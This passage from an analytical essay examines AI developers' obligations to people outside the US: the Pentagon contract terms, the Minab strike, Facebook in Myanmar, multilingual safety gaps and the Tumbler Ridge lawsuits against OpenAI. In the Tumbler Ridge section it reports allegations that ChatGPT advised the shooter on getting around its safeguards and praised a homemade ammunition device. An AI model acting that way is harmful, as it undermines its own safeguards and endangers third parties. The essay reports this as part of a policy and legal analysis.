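| OpenAI's first version | No "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information" | Citizens and permanent residents |
| OpenAI's addition of 2 March | No intentional "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals" | The same, plus non-citizen nationals such as most American Samoans |
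| Anthropic's contract, on weapons | No "lethal autonomous warfare" | Everyone |
| OpenAI's contract, on weapons | The AI will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where American rules require human control | Everyone, as far as those rules go |

American surveillance law defines a "U.S. person" as a citizen or permanent resident. Under that definition, OpenAI's clause does not protect a Kenyan student who lives in Ohio on a visa. The word "domestic" may also exclude an American citizen living in Nairobi.

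A ban on intentional surveillance of Americans does not protect people abroad, who are usually the ones an agency is watching. It also leaves gaps for Americans. Tech Policy Press asked what the words "intentional" and "deliberate" mean for Americans whose messages an agency picks up while watching someone else.

OpenAI's terms give people abroad some protection. Intelligence work must have a "defined foreign intelligence purpose", and OpenAI says the Pentagon affirmed that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) will not use its services without a new agreement. Since the NSA does most American electronic spying overseas, this exclusion may protect more foreigners than any other part of the deal. But OpenAI has not published the clause, and it could sign a new agreement at any time.

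The weapons terms apply regardless of nationality, and they matter most to people abroad because American forces fight there. But Amodei's reason for refusing was narrower than concern for foreigners. He thought fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to American defence, but that today's models were too unreliable, and he would not endanger "America's warfighters and civilians". It is unclear whether "America's" also applies to the civilians.

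### The lawsuits

On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which meant removing its products from the systems of the military and its contractors. Anthropic sued on 9 March. The government had used two statutes, so the dispute went to two courts, which disagreed.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism (Huamani, 2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's other risk label (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority held that a supplier can be a risk without any bad motive, because the law concerns "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant the law for saboteurs, and that the next supplier would now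 have to agree to the government's demands or risk the same label.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Morse expected the court to agree, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026)).

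Neither court had to rule on the rights of foreigners. But if the September ruling stands, a developer that refused to allow its model to be used for mass surveillance of foreigners could lose much more than one contract.

### Why American law treats foreigners differently

The companies took their distinction from American surveillance law. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. In 1990 the Supreme Court held that it did not apply when American agents searched a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico without a warrant, because he lacked a significant connection to the United States.

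Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the U.S. government collect the messages of foreigners outside the country and requires American companies to help. A special court approves the procedures each year but not the individual targets, who numbered about 292,000 in 2024. Officials may not target Americans under Section 702, but they do collect messages that Americans send to the targets.

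Executive Order 12333, signed by President Reagan in 1981, governs most American spying overseas. It lets agencies collect data in bulk without court approval. Wittes (2026), in *The Situation*, notes that the order generally restricts collection against Americans. A contract that allows "all lawful purposes" therefore permits most of what people ordinarily mean by mass surveillance of an Indonesian in Jakarta.

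President Biden's Executive Order 14086, from 2022, gave foreigners some protection. It allows American agencies to intercept communications only when this is necessary for an approved intelligence priority and proportionate to it, whatever the target's nationality. People in designated countries (the EU's members and a few neighbours, including Britain and Switzerland) can also complain, and a special review court can order a remedy, but complainants never learn whether they were being watched. People in other countries, such as Nigeria, cannot complain. The order also does not cover personal data that the Pentagon buys from brokers.

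Irion (2026), in *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans. What About Everyone Else?*, wrote in March that the order still stood but questioned how much protection it offers under Trump. Her doubt is reasonable, because in January 2025 Trump removed three members of the watchdog that reviews how agencies carry out the order, leaving it without a quorum. Even so, the EU's General Court upheld the transatlantic data agreement that depends on the order in September 2025.

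Germany's Constitutional Court held in 2020 that the right to private telecommunications protects foreigners abroad from German intelligence agencies. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights held that Britain owed a duty to two people living abroad who complained that it had intercepted their messages in Britain. The United States still maintains that its duties under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights apply only within its own territory.

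### Is surveillance at home worse?

A government can arrest its own people, take their jobs and stop them from organising, so it has much more power over them than over foreigners. If it can also watch every opponent, voters may lose the ability to replace it. Some of Anthropic's defenders on online forums made this argument, adding that most people's lives depend far more on their own government than on Washington. People abroad also have a stake in American democracy, since American voters are one of the few checks on how the US government treats foreigners.

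There are good reasons to ban mass surveillance at home first, but they don't justify allowing it abroad. People abroad cannot vote against the officials who watch them, and few can complain. States also use force against foreigners that they seldom use against citizens. American drones have killed people in Yemen and Pakistan partly on the basis of intercepted phone signals. A government can also pass what it learns to another. During the 1965–66 massacres in Indonesia, an American embassy official gave the Indonesian army lists of communists' names.

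Irion argues that if protection covers only domestic surveillance, the rest of the world becomes a legitimate target. AI makes this worse. Foreigners used to be protected in practice, though not by law, because agencies collected far more than their analysts and linguists could read. A model that can read millions of messages in Swahili removes that limit.

Foreign intelligence can protect people abroad too, as when the United States warned of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. But this is a better argument for spying on an army's commanders than for reading a whole country's messages. Miller's priority for compatriots covers only protecting people from others. Reading someone's private messages is the state's own act, so if privacy is a basic right, that priority does not justify a weaker rule for foreigners.

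A developer has even less reason to protect only Americans from surveillance. Amodei called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values", and the same objection applies to mass surveillance of Brazilian voters.

### The school in Minab

Military AI models also affect people abroad when they help choose what to bomb. On 28 February 2026, the day after Anthropic's deadline expired, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports that more than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults killed, according to Egypt Independent.

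American forces planned strikes with the Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in March that Maven combined radar, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture, found the unit best placed to attack a target and suggested how to attack it (Arms Control Association, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). A user can then order the strike in the same program, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*.

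Claude was part of Maven at the time, but accounts of what it did conflict. Tech Justice Law Project's *Brief of Amici Curiae Human Rights and Technology Justice Organizations* (2026), a court filing from five campaign groups, cites press reports that Claude suggested and ranked hundreds of targets and supplied their coordinates. A source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon* that the military was using Claude extensively in Iran but that Claude did not draw up target lists. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot apparently played no decisive part in choosing the school. None of these accounts establishes whether anyone used Claude for this strike.

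The evidence about the cause of the Iran school strike is better. Military planners believed that the site was a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people and old data. Public satellite images showed that the school had gained new walls and its own entrance, and The Decoder reported that the military missed a note identifying the building as a school. In September Bloomberg reported that an unreleased Pentagon review had found several contributing causes, including outdated imagery, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. Some headlines overstated this as a finding that AI was to blame. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. Newsweek reported in late November that the Pentagon had still not published its findings.

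The outdated data would probably have misled planners even without AI. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, compares Minab with an American strike on a hospital in Afghanistan in 2015, which killed at least 42 people before Claude existed. AI matters more because it allows a faster campaign, which leaves less time to catch old errors. The Pentagon struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. People could still have checked each target, since fifty teams sharing the work equally would have had over an hour for each. But the Pentagon has not said how many people reviewed the list or how long they took.

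Supporters of military AI say that it spares civilians by making strikes more accurate. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, found no evidence that early American use of Maven in Somalia had reduced harm to civilians. Harm rose after Maven was introduced, though other changes in the campaign may explain the increase.

### Whether Anthropic shares the responsibility

In June Amodei said he did not know what role Claude had played in the strike, which he called "a really terrible thing to happen". *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reports his view that Claude's use did not violate Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision. Amodei is right about the policy, since Anthropic refused only to let Claude power weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement, and the missiles that hit Minab were not such weapons.

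The campaign groups object to the policy itself. In a brief filed on 24 June in Judge Lin's court, in support of neither side, they argued that the dispute over full autonomy distracts from what the military already does with Claude. Commanders who have only seconds or minutes cannot check the mass of data behind a recommendation, and people tend to trust machines. The groups cite a study in which 39 of 40 participants followed faulty automated advice even though they could have checked it. They also cite a report that Maven generates its own legal justification for each strike. A rule that a human must decide protects hardly anyone if the person approving an attack only presses a button.

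This argument is persuasive about the safeguard. The groups also say that Anthropic is "potentially facilitating mass war crimes", which is much harder to show, and they rely largely on press reports. The laws of war require an army to take feasible precautions to verify its targets, and the United States may have failed to do so at Minab. But a war crime generally takes more than an honest mistake, and to be complicit, a company must at least know what it is helping with. In Tech Justice Law's *Tech and Human Rights Groups File Amicus Brief* (2026), Katherine Gallagher, a lawyer at the Center for Constitutional Rights, stresses that international law binds Anthropic and its officers as well as the Pentagon. Judge Lin, however, decided the case on free speech, fair procedure and procurement law.

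Amodei's ignorance helps Anthropic legally, but it is a weak moral defence. A company that sells a model for use in war can foresee, especially after Minab, that targeting data will sometimes be wrong, and it can ask its customer how the data is checked.

The families would struggle to get a hearing in any court. The United States carried out the bombing, so attribution is not an obstacle, but neither country belongs to the International Criminal Court, and the United States has ended the 1955 treaty under which Iran had sued it in the International Court of Justice. American law generally bars suits against the government over combat, and some courts have extended the bar to contractors. In 2024 a Virginia jury did order the contractor CACI to pay $42 million to three Iraqis over abuse at Abu Ghraib prison, and the company appealed. But CACI had interrogators at the prison, while a developer's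 software is less directly connected to the people it harms.

### What a developer could promise people abroad

A developer could start by removing nationality from the surveillance clause. It could refuse to help anyone read or analyse a population's private communications in bulk, wherever the population lives, and still allow intelligence work against particular suspects. Wittes, who was thinking of Americans, considered a related rule for Claude that would allow surveillance under Section 702 but not under Executive Order 12333. He rejected it because it did not cover other kinds of data, such as medical records. The rule would still help foreigners, because Section 702 requires the government to pick individual targets.

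Microsoft has already enforced a promise of this kind. In 2025, after journalists reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing Palestinians' phone calls on its cloud service, Microsoft cut off some of the unit's services, saying it does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft risked less by offending a foreign customer than an American developer would by offending the Pentagon.

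No developer can promise that its model will never contribute to a targeting mistake. But a developer could require the system to show how old its images are and to compare each target with public maps before a human approves it. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts favour this comparison, which might have flagged the school. The developer could also insist on a record of what its model contributed to each strike.

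Someone would have to read the records of which strikes relied on AI, and those records may not exist, because the American military told Airwars that it cannot tell whether specific strikes did. OpenAI says it can independently verify that its limits are followed, because its models run only in the cloud, with its own filters and with staff who hold security clearances. This is better than relying on a written policy. But OpenAI can check only the limits it has set, and secrecy would prevent its staff from telling the public what they saw. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract over a violation, though government contractors often have to keep working during a dispute.

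The Pentagon declared Anthropic a risk partly on the grounds that an executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president in January. A senior official wrote that this raised doubts about whether Anthropic might make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. Other developers will have noticed that merely asking how the military had used a model counted against the company.

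Congress and the Pentagon's inspector general are the obvious outside overseers because they can see classified records, but both answer to Americans. Sarah Shoker, a former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, told TechRadar that the biggest losers are "everyday people and civilians in conflict zones", and that layers of secrecy will make it hard to understand what military AI does to them. Allied governments could demand a role in oversight. Irion wants the EU to insist that Europeans' data get the same safeguards as Americans' data, and the EU has some leverage because American companies depend on the data agreement. Those safeguards would not help people elsewhere, such as Iranians, for whom Irion proposes binding international rules.

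Irion expects contract terms to fail and thinks only limits built into the model would reliably deter misuse. Such limits would be easier to build if they protected everyone, because the model would not have to determine anyone's nationality. In June, Anthropic could not sort its own users by nationality when the export order required it, and a model reading intercepted messages would often have even less information about who wrote them.

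## Facebook in Myanmar and chatbots in poorly tested languages

A company can also fail people abroad without any army or government asking it to, by offering a service it has hardly staffed or tested in their language. Facebook in Myanmar is the best-documented example. From August 2017 Myanmar's security forces killed thousands of Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in the west of the country, and drove more than 700,000 into Bangladesh. On 19 November 2026 the International Court of Justice held, by nine votes to six, that Myanmar had committed genocide. Solomon (2026), in *The ICJ Has Ruled on Myanmar’s Genocide. What About Facebook?*, notes that the Court had never before found a state responsible for genocide. The case was between two states, Gambia and Myanmar, so the Court could not rule on the conduct of Facebook's owner, now called Meta.

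### What Facebook knew

Facebook reached Myanmar in 2011 and spread so quickly that UN investigators later wrote that "Facebook is the Internet" there. According to Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022), Facebook staff admitted in mid-2014 that the company had one Burmese-speaking moderator for the country, who worked in Dublin.

People who knew Myanmar had been warning the company since November 2012, when Htaike Htaike Aung, of a local digital rights group, raised hate speech with its director of global public policy at a conference in Baku. In March 2015 Matt Schissler, an academic based in Yangon, gave a presentation at Facebook's headquarters in California. Over lunch an employee asked him whether Facebook could contribute to a genocide in Myanmar, and he said it could. Two months later David Madden, who ran a technology foundation in Yangon, told staff at the headquarters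 that Facebook risked playing the role radio had played in the Rwandan genocide. He repeated the warning in January 2017, seven months before the killings.

Facebook had also seen riots follow a false post in July 2014 that blamed two Muslim men for the rape of a Buddhist woman in Mandalay. Activists tried to alert the company through a private Facebook group it used for such concerns, but got no answer even when people were dying. When the authorities blocked Facebook on the third day, Schissler wrote to a contact at the company about it and got an immediate reply.

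The company then translated its rules into Burmese and released a set of "flower speech" stickers, which users could post under hateful content to object to it. Activists noticed that the algorithm counted each sticker as a sign of interest, so the stickers made the hateful posts more visible.

In 2017 the army ran its own campaign on Facebook. The International Court of Justice examined a network of 43 pages that the military ran or had links to. Solomon writes that 36 pages published more than 10,000 items of hate speech between July and December that year. The judges treated the campaign as part of the evidence that Myanmar intended genocide, but they rejected the claim that the posts were direct incitement to genocide by fourteen votes to one.

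The UN's fact-finding mission on Myanmar called the role of social media "significant". Its members had tried several times to report a post that branded a human rights defender a traitor and drew comments calling for his death, and they described Facebook's response as slow and ineffective. A consultancy commissioned by Facebook concluded in 2018 that the company had not done enough to stop people using the platform to incite violence (MediaPost, *Court Won't Revive Lawsuit Against Meta Over Rohingya Genocide*), and Facebook agreed.

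### Causing harm, contributing to it and being linked to it

The UN Guiding Principles, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, are the usual standard for judging a company's conduct here. They apply wherever a company operates, even where the local government does not respect human rights. They call on companies to find, prevent and account for harm, a process known as human rights due diligence. Companies are responsible for this process, whereas the no-harm rule requires due diligence of states.

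The table compares the six steps with Facebook's record. It draws on Amnesty's research and on a complaint by 16 Rohingya, as summarised by OECD Watch, a network of campaign groups.

| Step | What a company should do | Facebook in Myanmar |
|---|---|---|
| Commit | Adopt a public policy of respecting human rights | No such policy in 2017, the complainants say |
| Assess | Look for possible harm and consult the people at risk | Heard repeated warnings; commissioned an assessment after the killings |
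| Act | Change the product or the business to prevent harm | Translated its rules, released stickers, hired "dozens" of moderators in 2018 |
| Track | Check whether the changes work | Activists spotted the problem with the stickers |
| Report | Tell the public what it found and did | Published the assessment; never gave the number of Burmese moderators in 2017 |
| Remedy | Repair harm it caused or contributed to | Declined to fund a school project for refugees |

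A company's duties under the principles depend on its part in the harm. If it causes the harm, as when a factory poisons a river, it must stop and repair the damage. If it contributes by helping or encouraging someone else to do harm, it must end its contribution, press the others to stop, and share in the repair. If it is linked to the harm through a customer or supplier but has not contributed, it should use what influence it has, but it does not owe repair.

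For years, Facebook presented itself as a neutral platform that malicious people had misused and that had moderated too little, according to PBS News' *Amnesty report finds Facebook amplified hate ahead of Rohingya massacre in Myanmar* (2022). Although nobody argues that Facebook caused the killings of Rohingya, Amnesty says it contributed to them because its algorithms promoted whatever held people's attention, which hateful content did very well.

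Some of Amnesty's evidence for this is indirect, drawn from leaked company documents that mostly date from after 2017. Internal research from 2016 found that recommendations accounted for 64 percent of the people who joined extremist groups, but it studied German political groups. The stickers are better evidence because they show the algorithm promoting hateful posts in Myanmar itself. It is still impossible to say how many people would have died without Facebook, since the army had guns, radio and decades of discriminatory law on its side.

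The warnings make a stronger case that Facebook contributed to the harm. On the usual reading of the principles, a company can go from being linked to a harm to contributing to it if it knows others are using its product for grave abuses and does little about it. Facebook received more than a dozen warnings in five years and still had too few people who could read the posts.

If Facebook contributed to the harm, it owes a remedy. Refugees in Bangladesh asked Meta for $1 million for education in the camps. Amnesty International reports that schooling there needed $70.5 million in 2022 and had received 1.6 percent of it, so the request would nearly have doubled the money available. Meta replied that it does not directly engage in philanthropic activities. But the refugees were asking for a remedy, which a company that owes one cannot treat as optional.

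### How the lawsuits ended

In December 2021 Rohingya refugees sued Meta in California for $150 billion, and British lawyers sent the company a letter announcing a parallel claim (Reuters, *Rohingya refugees sue Facebook for $150 billion over Myanmar violence*, 2021). The trial judge dismissed the American case because the refugees had sued too late.

In April 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal on another ground in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms*. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users write. The refugees argued that they were suing over a badly designed product. The judges answered that choosing which posts to show people is part of publishing, and that the algorithm treated posts against the Rohingya like any others.

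All three judges nevertheless said that their court had stretched the immunity too far. They were bound by its earlier decisions, and two of them urged the full court to reconsider. Goldman, a law professor, sees the facts as a straightforward case for immunity (*Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230*). Two of the refugees asked the full court for a rehearing, which Meta opposed (Law360, *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*).

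The refugees' lawyers may have neglected their best argument. They alleged that people in Myanmar could post in Burmese but could report a post only in English. In 2025 the same court had let a claim about faulty reporting tools proceed against Twitter. But the lawyers mentioned this argument only once in their opening brief and left it out of their reply, so the judges held that they had forfeited it.

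Other routes have not succeeded so far. Business Post's *Rohingya refugees move to have claims against Meta heard in Irish court* reported 17 actions in Dublin. The 16 complainants went to the Irish office that mediates disputes under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. It passed the complaint to its American counterpart in June 2022, and OECD Watch lists no result. Solomon concluded in December 2026 that Myanmar had been held responsible but Meta had not.

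An AI developer could not rely on Section 230 so easily, because a chatbot writes its own replies.

### What is binding

Since the Guiding Principles are not binding and the OECD's offices can only mediate, a few countries have passed their own laws. Since 2017, France has required its largest companies to publish and carry out plans for preventing serious human rights abuses, including abuses by their suppliers.

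The European Union adopted similar rules for all its members in the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive of 2024, then cut them back in early 2026 before they had applied to any company. Member states have until July 2028 to write the directive into national law, and companies must comply from July 2029. It covers European companies with more than 5,000 employees and more than €1.5 billion in turnover, and foreign companies with more than €1.5 billion in turnover in the EU. Regulators will be able to fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. But the EU dropped the common rule on civil liability, so whether victims can sue depends on each country's law.

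Meta and Google are far above the directive's threshold, but it is less clear that the directive would have helped the Rohingya. It covers a company's own operations, its suppliers and those who distribute its products, but not what customers do with a product. A claimant would have to argue that designing a news feed or training a chatbot is one of the company's own operations. That is a reasonable argument, but no court has heard it.

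### Measuring safety by language

A chatbot developer can repeat Facebook's mistake by serving people in a language that hardly any of its staff can read. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, reports in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that safety training rarely takes place in languages other than English and that most multilingual safety tests cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. The main safety frameworks and laws do not require more.

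*AI Safety Is Designed in the West, and Failing Users Everywhere* (Chandran, 2026), an investigation for Rest of World, a news site that covers technology outside the West, includes examples of machine translation errors in Tigrinya, which about 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. The software turned smallpox into syphilis, gonorrhoea into diabetes, and intravenous antibiotics into intravenous insecticides. Werdmuller (2026), in *AI companies are at risk of making Silicon Valley's harmful mistakes*, quotes these errors and compares the developers with Facebook in Myanmar. The comparison fits in one respect, because a company that cannot read the output will not notice the mistake. But no chatbot company is known to have ignored five years of warnings about Tigrinya, as Facebook did about Myanmar.

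In *AI Misinformation Monitor*, Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025) tested the ten leading chatbots on news topics in seven languages for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. The chatbots repeated more false claims in Russian, Chinese and Spanish than in English. They failed more than half the time in Russian and Chinese, but that rate counts refusals to answer as failures, so it overstates the danger. Russian and Chinese have plenty of training text, so these gaps are not confined to small languages.

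Welo Data (2026) found a wider gap in languages with little training data. The share of unsafe replies on hate and discrimination rose from below 10 percent in English to between 40 and 50 percent in several of these languages. Some models did much better than others, which suggests that developers could close part of the gap. Welo Data sells multilingual data to AI companies, so it has a commercial interest in finding a problem. Its worst figures also come from one category of harm.

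A government-led test is less open to that suspicion. Singapore's AI safety institute and partners from ten regions tested two freely downloadable models with more than 6,000 prompts in ten languages, from Cantonese to Telugu, and found substantial differences in how the models behaved (Quantum Zeitgeist's *Multilingual LLM Evaluations of 6,000 Prompts Advance Global Model Safety*). Research published by Loyola University Chicago found that chatbots resisted conspiracy theories less in languages with little training data, and that Russian words turned up in their Ukrainian answers.

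These studies used different models and definitions of failure, so their results don't combine into a single figure, but they point in the same direction. The people who get the weakest protection may also rely on chatbots for the most serious tasks. Popken and Raman (2026), in *Building LLMs?*, interviewed 56 professionals and experts in 24 countries about law, education and journalism. Those in poorer countries tended to use chatbots more ambitiously, often in place of lawyers, teachers or journalists who were not available, and were more positive about the results than their counterparts in Europe and North America.

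### Whether local governments can protect their own people

Many developers would say that protecting Indonesians is the Indonesian government's job. Governments can block or fine a foreign service. At the start of 2026, users of the social network X were using its chatbot, Grok, to turn photographs of real women, and some of children, into sexualised images. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia blocked it a day later, followed by the Philippines. Britain's regulator opened an investigation on 12 January, and the European Commission opened one two weeks later. X restricted the feature within days, and by early February all three Asian governments had restored access.

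This is the best evidence for the reply, because countries with no leading developer of their own got quick results. In Mandalay, too, Facebook responded only after the authorities had blocked it. But by the time Indonesia acted, the images had spread and victims could not recall them. X also said it would block certain images of real people in places where they were illegal, so a woman's protection depended partly on whether her country had already outlawed them.

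The scandal was also unusually easy to see, because anyone who looked at the images could tell what was wrong with them. A health ministry gets no such warning when a chatbot tells a mother the wrong dose in Tigrinya, since the conversation is private and she may never learn that the answer was wrong. The developer has a record of the conversation but may have no staff who can read Tigrinya.

People in Myanmar could not rely on their government to protect them, because the danger came from the government itself. The army that drove out the Rohingya also ran Facebook pages that dehumanised them. Within days of seizing power in February 2021, it blocked Facebook to hamper its opponents. The power to block a foreign company's service can protect people, but a government can also use it to stop them from communicating with each other.

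People whose own government failed to protect them can have a weaker case in a foreign court as a result. The Rohingya plaintiffs asked the Californian court to apply Myanmar's law instead of Section 230. The judges accepted that Myanmar had a real interest in protecting people from attacks on Facebook, but found this interest "insufficiently incorporated into the positive law of the country". The plaintiffs' own expert could not find a single Myanmar case about a social media company. The Guiding Principles avoid this problem by making a company's responsibility independent of what the local state does.

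### Whether developers would leave small markets

A better reply from developers is that strict duties would drive them out of countries where they earn little. Companies do sometimes withdraw services. Since 2023 Meta has blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada rather than pay publishers there. But threats to leave are more common than departures. In 2025 Meta warned that it might have to shut down Facebook and Instagram in Nigeria over fines of about $290 million, but it stayed. OpenAI made the changes Italy's privacy regulator wanted and restored ChatGPT there in April 2023, about a month after the regulator had forced it offline.

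The threat to withdraw is more credible for a language like Tigrinya than for large markets like Nigeria and Italy. Suppose that testing and local reviewers cost $2 million a year, an invented figure, and that one speaker in ten uses the chatbot. That comes to about $2.20 a year for each user, and most users pay nothing. A manager who looked only at Tigrinya might well withdraw the chatbot in that language. Fifty such languages would cost $100 million a year, about an eighth of one percent of what Anthropic raised when it listed its shares. A large developer can afford the duty overall, even if it loses money on some languages.

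Withdrawal would also hurt people. A nurse in Tigray who loses a flawed translator may have no other, and the professionals whom Popken and Raman interviewed would lose help they value. This is a good reason not to demand perfection, but it does not justify giving unchecked medical answers in Tigrinya as confidently as in English, because the nurse cannot tell which ones are wrong.

In a language it has not tested, a developer could keep translation and ordinary conversation available, mark them as untested, and restrict answers about medicine or elections until someone has checked them. A rule requiring developers to test every language in which they offer a service would work best if a big market such as the European Union or California imposed it, because a developer could not avoid it by leaving a small market such as Eritrea.

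### Before launching in an untested language

Models often handle a language before anyone decides to offer it, so a developer first has to find out which languages its users already write in. For one it has not tested, such as Tigrinya, the Guiding Principles would then require roughly the following:

1. Talk to speakers before launch, including people whom the majority or the government mistreats. In Myanmar, a panel made up only of Burmese-speaking Buddhists might have missed what the Rohingya feared.
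2. Have native speakers write the tests around what people will use the chatbot for. Popken and Raman argue that tests should match specific human rights risks, and translated English questions will miss local slurs, medicines and rumours.
3. Run enough tests to support the claim. If 300 independent questions produce no dangerous answer, the developer can be about 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 1 percent. To show that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 questions without a dangerous answer.
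4. Compare the results with English, and restrict the topics where the gap is large.
5. Hire people who can read the language, provide a way to report problems in it, and give local groups a contact who will answer in an emergency. One moderator in Dublin was not enough for Myanmar.
6. Keep testing after launch. Amnesty International recommends due diligence throughout the life of an algorithm, and an update that improves a chatbot in English may make it worse in Tigrinya.
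7. Publish the results for each language, including the failures, so that a hospital can decide whether to rely on the chatbot.
8. Set money aside and explain, in Tigrinya, how someone who has been harmed can claim it.

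## Canadian victims of the Tumbler Ridge shooting against OpenAI

Canadian victims of the Tumbler Ridge shooting are suing OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco, in a case that raises the question of what a developer owes people abroad. The Rohingya refugees lost in California before any judge had decided whether Facebook owed them anything. On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT over conversations about gun violence but had not told the police.

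### What OpenAI knew

Both sides agree on the main events. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged Van Rootselaar's account and passed it to human reviewers. According to The Next Web (2026), about a dozen employees looked at the conversations, and some of them recommended contacting the Canadian police. The company's leaders decided against it and closed the account. Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI says it found only after her name became public.

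Two weeks after the shooting, OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote to Canada's AI minister to explain why the company had not reported the account to the police (O'Leary, 2026). She wrote that OpenAI had not seen "credible and imminent planning", which was its threshold for a referral. She said the company had since made its criteria more flexible, because someone planning an attack may not mention the target, means and timing to a chatbot, and would now refer the same account. In April Sam Altman apologised in a letter to the town.

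The victims say OpenAI's investigators found a "credible threat of gun violence against real people" and urged the company to alert the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). Some also say the public relations department, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, calls it "absolutely false" that Lehane took part (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). No court has tested either account. The allegation about Lehane's department would matter a great deal to a jury, but whether OpenAI had a duty to call the police doesn't depend on which executive decided not to.

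The two sides also disagree about what ChatGPT did. The magazine Mother Jones reported that the chatbot advised Van Rootselaar on getting around its safeguards and called a homemade ammunition device "super cute", according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI replies that ChatGPT refused her more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). Both accounts could be true, since ChatGPT could have refused those requests and still helped with others.

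### Why Canadians are suing in California

In March the family of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old whom Van Rootselaar shot three times, filed the first suit against OpenAI, in the Supreme Court of British Columbia. They soon withdrew it, and in April they and other families filed seven suits in San Francisco. On 2 September, people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, filed thirty more. *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that the province's premier, David Eby, blamed these suits on OpenAI's decision to leave mediation. On 21 September the province filed its own suit and promised to spend any proceeds on the town, including on a new school.

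The families' main reason for moving their case to California was money. Mach (2026) interviewed John Rice, one of their lawyers, in *Broader remedies, no caps on damages*. British Columbia's wrongful death law mostly compensates for income that the dead person would have provided, so the parents of a dead child can recover almost nothing. Canadian courts also cap damages for pain and suffering at about C$475,000, even for an injury like Gebala's, and have never awarded more than C$1.5 million in punitive damages in a civil case. California lets parents claim for the loss of a child's love and companionship, and generally has no such cap. Rice pointed out that ten times the Canadian record for punitive damages would be C$15 million, and that OpenAI had just raised more than $100 billion.

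The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, gave another reason, that OpenAI made its decision in the United States. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, reports that the company refused a request from Sharma's government for the conversations.

OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the cases. In September it argued that they belong in British Columbia, and in a motion that became public on 7 December it argued that it had no legal duty to alert the police. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley had not ruled on either argument by 8 December. On 3 December she refused to seal the chat logs quoted in the court papers, apart from instructions for making weapons and references to third parties. OpenAI had based its request for sealing partly on British Columbian privacy law and the RCMP's investigation, but Corley noted that no British Columbian authority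 had asked for sealing and that the province opposed it. The affected state has already obtained more through a Californian court than it did by asking OpenAI, though the parties are still arguing over the complete logs.

### When someone must warn of another person's violence

Anglo-American law usually imposes no duty to protect a stranger from a third person, so someone who overhears a threat in a bar and says nothing has done nothing unlawful. The best-known exception is *Tarasoff* (1976), a California case in which a patient told his therapist at a state university that he meant to kill a young woman, and later killed her. The California Supreme Court held that the therapist's relationship with the patient created a duty to take reasonable care to protect the woman. The legislature later narrowed this duty to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim.

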